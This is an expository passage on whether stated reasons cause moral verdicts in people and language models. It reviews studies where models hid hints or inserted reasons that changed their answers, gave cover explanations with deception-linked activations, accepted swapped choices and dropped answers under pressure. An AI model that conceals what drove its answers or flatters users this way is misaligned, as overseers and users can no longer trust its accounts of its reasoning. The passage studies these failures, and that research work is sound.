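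The same thing could have happened with the action principle. Someone who sees the two stories together can spot the difference between acting and not acting, even if they didn't have it in mind earlier. Cushman and colleagues therefore say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it. If people can't state a principle, they probably didn't reason from it consciously, but people who can state it may have discovered it only when asked.

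The study also resolves an ambiguity in the dumbfounding research between not knowing the principle behind a verdict and being unable to justify that principle. A student who says "It's just wrong for a brother and sister to have sex" may have stated exactly the principle behind the verdict, even if they can't justify it further.

Kohlberg's interviewers could not detect any of this, because his method assumed that the principles people cited were the ones they had used.

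### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers can explain at length the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers judge cases by such principles or choose principles to fit judgments they have already made.

In one study, philosophers and non-philosophers read moral cases in different orders. In one pair of cases, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar, either by switching it onto a track where it kills one person or by pushing a man in front of it. People who read about the push first tended to condemn both acts, while those who read about the switch first tended to approve of the switch and condemn only the push. The order is irrelevant to whether either act is right, yet it affected philosophers' judgments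 as much as anyone else's.

At the end, the participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which would justify treating the two cases differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had seen the switch first, and 46% if they had seen the push first. When the order of two pairs of cases swayed opinion in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Specialists in ethics were no steadier, at 62% against 29%.

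Schwitzgebel thinks some philosophers let the order of the cases sway their verdicts, then chose a principle that made those verdicts look consistent. One reader of that article objected that there is nothing wrong with judging particular cases first and then looking for a principle that fits them, as many philosophers do on purpose. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way might be true, but if philosophers accept or reject it depending on which case they read first, it can't have been guiding their judgments all along.

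The reply is convincing if the effect is real, which is less certain than it looked in 2012. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. The order of the cases again changed people's verdicts. Participants gave the push and the switch the same rating 24% of the time if the switch came first and 45% if the push did. Philosophers did no better than the others, even if they claimed expertise on these cases, and making people wait and reflect before answering didn't help.

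But the effect on principles disappeared. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch first, and 62% after seeing the push first. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original, so the 2012 result may still be right. One new result also suggested that cases can affect principles. Philosophers who had read about a man being pushed were less likely to say that harming someone face to face is morally better (22%) than those who had read about a man dropped through a trapdoor (32%). Overall, there is strong evidence that the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts, but mixed evidence that their principles follow.

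### Reasoning that happened earlier

Even when a verdict comes as a sudden feeling, earlier reasoning may have shaped that feeling. Someone might read about factory farming, argue about it for months and reluctantly give up meat. Ten years later, a plate of bacon immediately disgusts them. If they say that eating it is wrong because pigs suffer, they are describing an argument that led to their verdict, even though they didn't repeat it at the table.

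The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom made this kind of reply to Haidt in 2003, and Railton's work on how experience shapes intuitions supports it. Their reply shows that an experiment on a single afternoon can miss reasoning that happened years earlier. But it doesn't make stated reasons more trustworthy, because another person may have grown up in a vegetarian family, felt the same disgust since childhood and picked up the argument later. Both people would give the same explanation with the same sincerity. Their reactions to bacon grown from cells without a pig would be a better clue. If their concern is suffering, their objection should weaken, though a feeling that began with an argument can remain even when the argument no longer applies.

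### Justifying a verdict without causing it

A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true because it vaguely resembles another one, and find a proof a year later. The proof played no part in the guess, but it is still an excellent reason to believe the theorem. Similarly, Ann's point about the patient's right to know may be a good reason to condemn the doctor's lie, even if she thought of it only after condemning him. A reason justifies a verdict if it actually supports the verdict, and causes it if the person would have been less likely to reach that verdict without the reason.

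This is a good defence of moral argument against the more cynical readings of Haidt. Someone asking for advice may care only whether the reasons are good, and can check that without knowing where they came from. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer how the adviser reasons. To predict what Ann will say about the next doctor, we need to know what moved her this time. If it was dislike of the doctor, she may not make her excellent argument about patients' rights when the doctor is a friend.

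A reason invented after one verdict can also influence a later one. Ann may take her own argument seriously and apply it next time, even to a friend. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the opinions people were tricked into defending might have lasted if they had not revealed the trick.

### When people's reasons are accurate

People can still be right about their own reasons. If a stranger walks up to you and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and few other causes seem plausible. The evidence on moral judgment roughly fits this. Most people could name the difference between acting and not acting, which is easy to see and widely thought to matter, but most couldn't name the difference between a means and a side effect, which is harder to see.

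Giving an inaccurate reason for a choice feels much the same as giving an accurate one. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel sure of an explanation when it is plausible and comes to mind easily, and a false explanation can be both. The passers-by who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings were not aware of guessing. Asking people how confident they are, or asking them to try harder, is therefore unlikely to separate accurate reasons from invented ones, and making the philosophers reflect for fifteen seconds did not help them.

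Researchers can distinguish real reasons from invented ones, at least for a group, by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the verdicts change. They learned that position affected people's choice of stockings by comparing positions on a table, and that the distinction between means and side effects affected moral verdicts by comparing stories that differed only in that respect. They can seldom tell what caused one person's verdict on one occasion, but they can give a language model the same case afresh with a single detail changed.

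## Testing whether stated reasons fixed a model's verdict

A researcher can put the same case to a language model a thousand times, each time in a new conversation. Unlike a psychologist with a human subject, the researcher can also rewrite reasoning the model has produced and let it continue from the altered text. A researcher with access to the model's internal computations can also record or change them while it decides.

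These options allow direct tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasons determined its answer. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone can download their internal numbers and read their full chain of thought.

### Adding a cue

The most common method works like the stockings experiment. Researchers plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) sets out a typical version:

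1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again in a fresh conversation, adding a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of those explanations give the cue as a reason for the answer. Noting that the professor has an opinion is not enough.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. In one of their tests, every worked example in the prompt listed the correct answer first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models then favoured the first answer to the new question too. Their step-by-step explanations didn't mention this pattern.

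In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is no sign that it includes what changed the answer.

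Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Hints that appealed to sycophancy had one of the lowest rates, 53.9%. This matters for moral questions because people asking for moral advice often reveal what they want to hear.

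The exact figures depend on the grader. Young found that overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when the same 10,276 explanations were classified in three ways. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek-R1 is not much larger than that, but the gap between Young's lowest and highest models is far too large to be due to grading alone.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and a keyword search counts passing mentions. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

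### A moral example with numbers

Suppose researchers record a model's verdicts on 200 short moral cases, including one about a doctor who lies to a patient. They then run each case again with an added line saying that a professor of ethics holds the opposite view. The model switches to the professor's view in 60 cases, and the professor's view appears as a reason in 15 of the 60 explanations. The acknowledgment rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

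Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a model's word choice is partly random. If the researchers rerun all 200 cases without the professor and 10 verdicts flip, then about 10 of the 60 switches were probably chance. Even if all 10 are among the 45 switches whose explanations didn't credit the professor, the other 35 explanations left out something that decided the verdict.

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of their students had thought of Tide because of the word pairs. With a model, researchers can get much closer to identifying what caused a verdict by running the same case many times. If the model condemns the doctor in 1 of 20 runs when the professor's opinion is left out and in 19 of 20 when it is included, the opinion almost certainly made the difference. An explanation that mentions only the patient's right to know leaves out the deciding factor.

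The 140 cases in which the verdict stayed the same show little, because the model may have ignored the professor, or the professor may have influenced it, but not enough to change the verdict.

The published rates come from questions with a correct answer, so they may not hold for moral cases. A model that follows a bad hint on a physics question has to argue for a false answer, and its argument may look strained. Many moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so a model that adopts the view of a professor of ethics can write a reasonable explanation without mentioning the professor.

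### Editing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and rewording it. Young reports that the effect varied considerably by type of task.

To try this on the Heinz case, a researcher could take a five-sentence chain of thought that ends in favour of stealing and ask the model for a verdict after showing it none of the sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on. If the model chooses stealing in 98% of runs before it reads any of the reasoning, the five sentences can't have added much. If it chooses stealing in half the runs until it reads the third sentence, which is about the value of life, and in 95% afterwards, that sentence probably mattered.

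*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a refinement in which the model continues many times from different points in its reasoning. This can show whether a hint works through one obviously bad step or through a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without appearing in the text.

In an appendix to *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues describe a replacement test on moral cases. They replaced three models' own reasoning about 30 dilemmas with their experts' arguments for opposite actions. Depending on the model, the choice changed 1.3% to 9.6% of the time when the argument supported the action the model had already chosen, and 80.7% to 92.3% of the time when it supported the other action.

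So the reasoning text can control a moral verdict, and the small changes in the first condition show that this effect wasn't due to the unfamiliar writing. These results don't justify Chiu and colleagues' further conclusion that chains of thought are probably faithful in these cases. An expert's argument for an action usually makes clear which action it favours, so a model could copy the conclusion and ignore the reasons. A more informative test would delete every sentence that names the preferred action, or keep the conclusion and replace the reasons with ones from a different dilemma.

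Their other evidence is a correlation of 0.47, across 14 models, between the quality of a model's reasoning and the quality of its final responses, after correcting for length. This is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a strong correlation would show only that models that produce better reasoning also tend to produce better final responses.

A model's verdicts don't always become more accurate when it writes out its reasoning. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's overview of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on a set of moral questions by 4%. Asking the model to imagine how things could have gone differently raised accuracy by 9% to 16%.

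### Asking the model afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into a model's private chain of thought, then asked the model to explain its answer. They used requests with predictable answers, such as a request to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always produces a list that includes Einstein. At the start of the chain of thought, they inserted an instruction to leave him out. The reason given in the "extreme" version was hatred of humans. In the "plausible" version, it was that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name.

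The model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The table gives averages over 50 such requests.

| Model | Expected item included, no insertion | After extreme reason | After plausible reason | Extreme reason admitted | Plausible reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
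| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons strongly affected the lists, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned them and instead cited other factors, such as a diversity of fields. One of the few replies that disclosed the inserted instruction called it "a critical error on my part", so the text was evidently still available to that model.

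Hao and colleagues also found that internal patterns associated with deception and sycophancy became active during the false explanations. They describe this as concealment, which may be right, but training could explain part of the effect. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, so a model may be unlikely to write the true explanation whether or not it internally represents that explanation as true. The plausible reasons avoid this problem, and two of the three models still left them out most of the time.

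This pattern is worrying for moral explanations, even though the lists have nothing to do with morality. If a model had sided with Heinz for an objectionable reason, training would make that reason the one it was least likely to give when a user asked why.

### Swapping the verdict

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments for 15 models. Each model compared two chatbot replies, chose the better one and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that one stronger.

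Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Most models did much better than the people in the Swedish park, but they had the advantage that their first explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the swap rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also did significantly worse, while six remained nearly perfect. Some models therefore seem to have noticed the swap by comparing the claim with their earlier explanation.

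Wu also correctly told the models what they had chosen, then pressed them to change their answers. Across 13 models, the median rate of changing the answer was 91.4%. A model may therefore abandon its choice when a user objects, even with an accurate record of what it chose.

These were choices between chatbot replies, and a test using moral judgments could turn out differently. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of moral dumbfounding on models. Copying Haidt's interview would be a poor test, since a model that gives in to pressure so easily might abandon its verdict on Julie and Mark just because the interviewer kept arguing. Researchers could instead write versions of the story that each remove one possible reason for condemning the siblings, such as the risk of pregnancy or the danger of discovery, and give each version to the model in a new conversation. If the model condemned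 the siblings equally often in every version while always citing whichever harm was left, its explanations would look invented.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison on moral cases. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, they wrote 640 cases in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and gave their reasons after deciding in the other.

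An LLM judge sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning based on outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or someone's future contribution to society. The other eight were deontological, meaning based on duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The judge's labels agreed well with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1.

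The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist reasons, so a score of 1 means that every reason was about outcomes and −1 that every reason was about principles. They also scored how often models favoured the larger group when the groups differed in size, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards outcomes, all cases | 0.052 | 0.230 |
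| Cases about age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Cases about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Cases about social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Cases about fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Favouring the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

On average, the reasons in the chains of thought were split almost evenly, with about 53% consequentialist (an overall lean of 0.052), although according to the paper's summary they favour principles. The main finding is the shift towards outcomes when the reasons came after the verdict, when about 62% were consequentialist (a lean of 0.230).

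Models that decided first talked more about outcomes, yet the last row shows that they saved fewer people. One possible explanation is that the consequentialist types of reason include life expectancy and social contribution, so a model that had saved one doctor over five criminals could defend the choice by its consequences. Samway and colleagues similarly suggest that models that decide first may rely on associations with groups of people, then justify the choice by its consequences.

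They also compared models with one another. A model's verdicts were more closely related to how often it gave a certain type of reason when it gave its reasons before the verdict rather than after. They take this as a sign that reasons given first are more faithful, but accept that they can't establish causes.

The comparison is limited because the verdicts changed along with the reasons. A model that saves different people should give different reasons, even if its stated reasons are faithful both times. A cleaner test would use only cases where a model reached the same verdict in both conditions. If its reasons still shifted towards outcomes, at least one set would have to be incomplete.

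A model's verdict can also affect what it writes afterward. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was more likely to stick with its first answer when it could see that answer. When the researchers said the answer came from another model, seeing it made no significant difference. So a model that has written "Heinz should steal the drug" may keep defending that verdict partly because it is its own.

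### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In response to the cue experiments, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't list everything that goes on in a model, and that researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Similarly, a judge who rules against a company may give three good legal reasons and not mention being in a bad mood. The mood may have changed the ruling, but the legal reasons could still have influenced it more.

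To test this, they took explanations that had not credited a hint and replaced each one with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the explanation must have affected that answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in up to 72% for one of the larger models. With the cue test alone, they would have dismissed these explanations. In many settings, though, most answers stayed the same after the whole explanation was removed.

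They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. "Old" reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and "new" reasoning is what it wrote when it was given the hint but didn't mention it.

Direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

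In the doctor case, suppose the model condemns the lie with probability 0.10 without the professor and with its old reasoning. Adding the professor but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Using the new reasoning without the professor raises it from 0.10 to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.45. Most of the professor's influence would then have passed through the new reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentions the professor.

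With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the unmentioned hint changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the answer. This is good evidence that such reasoning can affect a model's verdict. But a reader of the new reasoning would still think the model chose its answer because of the patient's right to know, and wouldn't know that the hint had led it to that argument.

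Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated attempts is weaker. One model, Gemma 3 4B, had a nearly 90% chance of crediting the professor at least once in 16 attempts, which they see as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But a model that credits the professor in only 13% of its explanations would have about the same chance (89%), and users normally see only one explanation. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

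The LLM judge used to detect acknowledgments of the hint was poor. Only 36% of the explanations it marked as crediting the hint did so, and it missed more than two-thirds of the explanations that credited it. The findings held when the two main checks were repeated using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

### When the task needs the written steps

If models are like people in this respect, their stated reasoning should be more faithful on tasks that they can't do without it. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so their written working is likely to show how they got the answer, whereas almost anyone can decide whether Heinz should steal without writing anything down.

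Zaman and Srivastava's results fit this idea. One of their hints stated the answer in a block of data at the top of the prompt, and its influence mostly bypassed the small models' reasoning. A subtler hint marked the answer with black squares, and more of its influence passed through the reasoning. They suggest that a model which already has the answer uses the reasoning to justify it, while a model with only a faint clue has to work towards an answer. However, their comparison varied the kind of hint while the questions stayed equally hard.

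The results for moral cases are mixed. Samway and colleagues' models chose differently when they reasoned first, so the written steps must have affected their choices. But the same models could also give a verdict without reasoning first, and a model that can answer this way may write reasoning that has no effect on its verdict. Faithfulness is probably easier to achieve in a long case with conflicting facts than in a one-line question about lying.

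### Looking inside the model

As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked in the activations of 14 models for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For care, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model about 200 short scenarios about care and record its activations at the last token of each.
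2. Do the same with scenarios about other things, and subtract their average from the average for care. The result is a list of numbers, v, that serves as a "care direction".
3. While the model answers a moral questionnaire, replace its activations h with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards care and a negative one pushes it away.

Answers shifted smoothly the expected way for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern. The directions also existed in base models, so preference training had not created them. Later training did change how strongly they affected the answers.

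This experiment is better evidence than any justification a model gives that models contain something corresponding to moral concerns and that it can affect their answers. But the answers were ratings on a questionnaire, not verdicts on dilemmas. The experiment also shows what happens when someone intervenes on the care direction, which may not explain how the model answers when nobody does.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used probes, which are simple programs trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. It found that a model's representation of a dilemma partly combined the conflicting moral concerns, but most of it was specific to that conflict. The paper concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". If so, the verdict is not always settled once the model has read the case, and reasoning could still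 affect it. However, a probe can only show that information is present, and the model may not use it.

To test an explanation, researchers would have to apply these methods to the verdict it explains. Suppose a model's answers support Heinz in 90% of runs and give his wife's suffering as the reason. The researchers could remove the care direction while the model produces its verdict. If support fell to 30%, and removing unrelated directions of the same size made little difference, the explanation would have included something that affected the verdict. If support stayed at 90% but fell when they removed the loyalty direction instead, the stated reason would look invented.

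### Do models know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge was that people should explain themselves better than an outsider could. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the results for models are mixed on this standard. In 2025, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and these models predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour. That same year, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

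Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-knowledge by inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. When Lindsey inserted the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and could not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state in some way before reporting it, which Lindsey could test only indirectly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

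Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have used a trace of its earlier state, which Wu's models did not need to do, but the experiment also shows that researchers can fake that trace.

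Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three smaller open models a stricter task. They inserted a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model to say where, or to answer "none". Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time, and the models averaged 44% to 66%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because they used only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. When they inserted nothing, the Llama model correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time.

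Critics say that a model could pass such tests by detecting only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that this wouldn't reveal which of nine concepts the researchers inserted, and that under some prompts models' answers do contain information about which one it was. The reply seems right, but noticing an inserted concept is much simpler for a model than knowing why it sided with Heinz. To know that, it would have to identify which of many ordinary considerations decided its verdict.

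A more practical approach is to query a copy of the model instead of relying on introspection. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can't reliably say what they would have decided if they hadn't known a user's opinion. When the researchers let a model send the case to a copy of itself with the user's opinion removed, it could read the copy's answer, which a person has no way to do.

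### When a faithful explanation isn't moral reasoning

Suppose a model writes, "I condemned the doctor because a professor of ethics did," and every test confirms it. The explanation is completely faithful, but it describes deference to an authority. The model would have approved of the lie if the professor had. A model could also report faithfully that it condemned the doctor because the story contained the word "lied". MINT Research describes a 2022 study in which models' judgments about when to break a rule depended heavily on particular words.

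Faithfulness also doesn't require a model to have noticed the right facts. A model taking Kilov and colleagues' test could overlook the dying grandmother's request, decide on the basis of hospital costs, and accurately explain its decision. A high faithfulness score would then confirm that the model had reasoned from the wrong facts.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't rule out moral reasoning either. A model's verdicts might depend on what each patient wanted to know, as they should, while its explanations always cite the law. People who read only the explanations would think the model was just applying the law. A researcher who changed the patients' wishes and saw the verdicts change would learn that the verdicts depended on those wishes.

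## Consistency across cases and with conduct

A respondent's verdict about one patient, however well explained, is weak evidence of how that respondent would judge the next. Some researchers therefore look for a pattern across many answers, and others compare what respondents say with what they do.

### Rating the other side's arguments

In the 1970s the German psychologist Georg Lind began designing what is now called the Moral Competence Test. He wanted to know whether people can recognise a good argument for the side they oppose.

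Respondents read two stories. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find proof that managers are bugging them, and in the other, a doctor gives a dying woman the lethal dose she has asked for. Each story comes with six arguments for the decision and six against, one for each of Kohlberg's stages (Lind, 2017, *From Donders’ Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*). Respondents rate all 24 arguments from −4 to +4.

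The result is the C score, which is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the stages of the arguments account for:

C = 100 × (variation between stages ÷ total variation)

The table gives invented ratings of the doctor story by two people who both think the doctor was right.

| Stage of argument | Clara: for | Clara: against | David: for | David: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
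| 2 | +2 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | +3 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | +4 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 6 | +4 | −2 | +4 | +2 |

Each person's ratings average zero, so the total variation is the sum of the squared ratings, which is 116 for Clara and 68 for David. For the variation between stages, we average the two ratings at each stage, square the averages, add them up and double the result, because each average stands for two ratings. Clara's averages are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives 8, and her C score is 8 ÷ 116, or 7. David's are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 56, and his C score is 56 ÷ 68, or 82. (Few real people score that high, and the real test uses both stories.)

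Clara and David both gave +4 to the Stage 6 argument for the doctor, so we can't tell them apart by that rating. Clara liked the argument mainly because it supported her side. David also favours his own side by two points at every stage, but he rates a strong argument against the doctor above a weak one for the doctor.

The formula doesn't depend on which stages a person prefers. If David reversed his ratings, so that "the doctor will go to jail" ranked highest, he would still score 82. Lind intended to measure people by their own principles instead of the tester's. He also reports that people with higher scores prefer the higher stages more clearly, as his theory predicts. But a score that rewards any fixed order may reward rigidity. Two American samples totaling 772 people broadly met Lind's own criteria for a valid test. However, after the researchers controlled for which stages people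 preferred, those with higher C scores tended to have less democratic attitudes and be more dogmatic.

Lind also claims that nobody can fake a higher score, and that if they could, it wouldn't be a competence test. This is reasonable, because a faker would need the ability the test measures to rate opposing arguments by their quality. However, someone who knew the scoring formula would only have to spot which arguments belong to the same stage and rate them equally, which takes some skill but no willingness to be fair to the other side.

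Published results for language models are hard to find. A high score would be weak evidence anyway, because a model that has learned Kohlberg's theory could sort the arguments by stage. A low score would be more informative, since it would suggest that the model rates arguments higher when they support its verdict. Researchers could ask for each rating in a new conversation, so that the model can't compare matching arguments. They could also tell the model that it has already sided against the doctor, and check whether its ratings shift to favor that side.

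### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

The table applies Joshua May's test, that verdicts should respond only to morally relevant reasons, to the doctor who lies to a patient.

| Change to the case | What should happen to a verdict against the doctor |
|---|---|
| The doctor has a different surname | Nothing |
| The question is "Was the lie acceptable?" instead of "Was the lie wrong?" | The answer changes from yes to no, but the verdict stays the same |
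| The user mentions liking the doctor | Nothing |
| The patient had asked never to hear bad news | It should weaken |
| Because of the lie, the patient refused a treatment that would have worked | It should get stronger |
| The patient's family asked for the lie | It depends on the respondent's moral views |

A change to a case can matter without reversing the model's verdict. A model might condemn a doctor's lie both because the patient wanted the truth and because lies damage trust in doctors, so removing one reason leaves the other. Researchers should therefore run each version of the case many times and check whether the model condemns the doctor more or less often.

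Changes meant to be irrelevant can also introduce relevant facts. A new surname may suggest that the patient comes from a country where families usually hear a diagnosis first. Replacing "lied" with "didn't tell the whole truth" changes what the doctor did. If the model's verdict changes after an edit like these, it may be because the model picked up on a relevant difference.

The family's request has no answer that is correct for everyone, but researchers can check a model's verdicts against its own stated view. If that view is that a family's wishes can't justify deceiving a patient, then adding those wishes to a case shouldn't make the verdict more lenient. This is close to Lind's idea of scoring people by their own standards.

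### Values in general and in particular

In 2024 José Luiz Nunes and colleagues compared models' general values with their judgments of particular acts. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about which moral concerns matter, such as fairness or loyalty, and another about how wrong people's actions were in short scenes where they violated those concerns. Compared with people, both models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire. But their general values didn't match their judgments of the scenes, which the researchers called hypocrisy. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites the study as a reason not to infer stable moral beliefs from test results.

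"Hypocrisy" is a strong word, because a hypocrite pretends to hold a value, whereas these models may just have responded differently to two dissimilar questionnaires. The models are also old. Later researchers asked the more basic question of whether a model's choices between particular wrongs fit any ranking of values. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether the choices of 39 models looked more like the pursuit of a consistent goal than like random picks. Two models passed at a strict statistical threshold, and five more passed at a looser one.

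In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of this test on five models, including GPT-5.2. The models were given pairs of acts that violated different principles, such as loyalty and physical care, and picked the worse act. If a model picks cruelty as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should also pick cruelty as worse than disloyalty, because circular choices can't come from any ranking.

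Each model received 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking if the model had to favour the higher-ranked option at least half the time, but only eight did if it had to do so at least 90% of the time. Swapping which act came first changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of seven kinds in one order and the second least bad in the other.

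The results looked much better when Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers. Four of the five models then had nearly the same sensible ranking, with harm to people's bodies at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Most people in earlier research put the same two principles first and last. But for three of these models, the pooled ranking matched none of their 12 sets.

A small invented example shows how this can happen:

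| How often the model picks | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty as worse than unfairness | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Unfairness as worse than disloyalty | 45% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Cruelty as worse than disloyalty | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On average, cruelty ranks worst, followed by unfairness and then disloyalty. But disloyalty ranks worse than unfairness in set 1, and unfairness ranks worse than cruelty in set 2. Many reports of what a model "values" are based on averages like these.

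Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the first token of the answer, before any reasoning, so the models might have been more consistent if they had reasoned first. The difference would probably have been small, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only a little more stable. People also reverse moral choices when the order changes, as the philosophers did with the trolley cases.

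### When consistency isn't enough

A perfectly consistent ranking could have nothing to do with morality. If a model always picked the act whose description came later in the alphabet, it would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat a ranking as necessary for weighing values, but not as proof of it.

Training can also improve one kind of consistency while leaving a model easy to sway. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a small model by having it judge its own moral arguments and rewarding the ones it rated best. The model became more decisive but also easier to sway. Both changes appeared in all three training runs, though nobody has tested whether they also occur in larger models or with a separate judge.

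In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin, Joshua May and others describe a more general difficulty, which they call the facsimile problem. A model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding, and you can't tell from good answers alone whether it is doing so. They want researchers to use both adversarial and confirmatory tests.

An adversarial test is designed to expose imitation. It could use a version of the Heinz story in which the druggist offers the drug for free and Heinz breaks in anyway. A model that had only learned to associate Heinz with the value of life might still defend the theft. A confirmatory test looks for successes that imitation would be unlikely to produce, such as verdicts that follow the morally relevant facts through dozens of unfamiliar cases.

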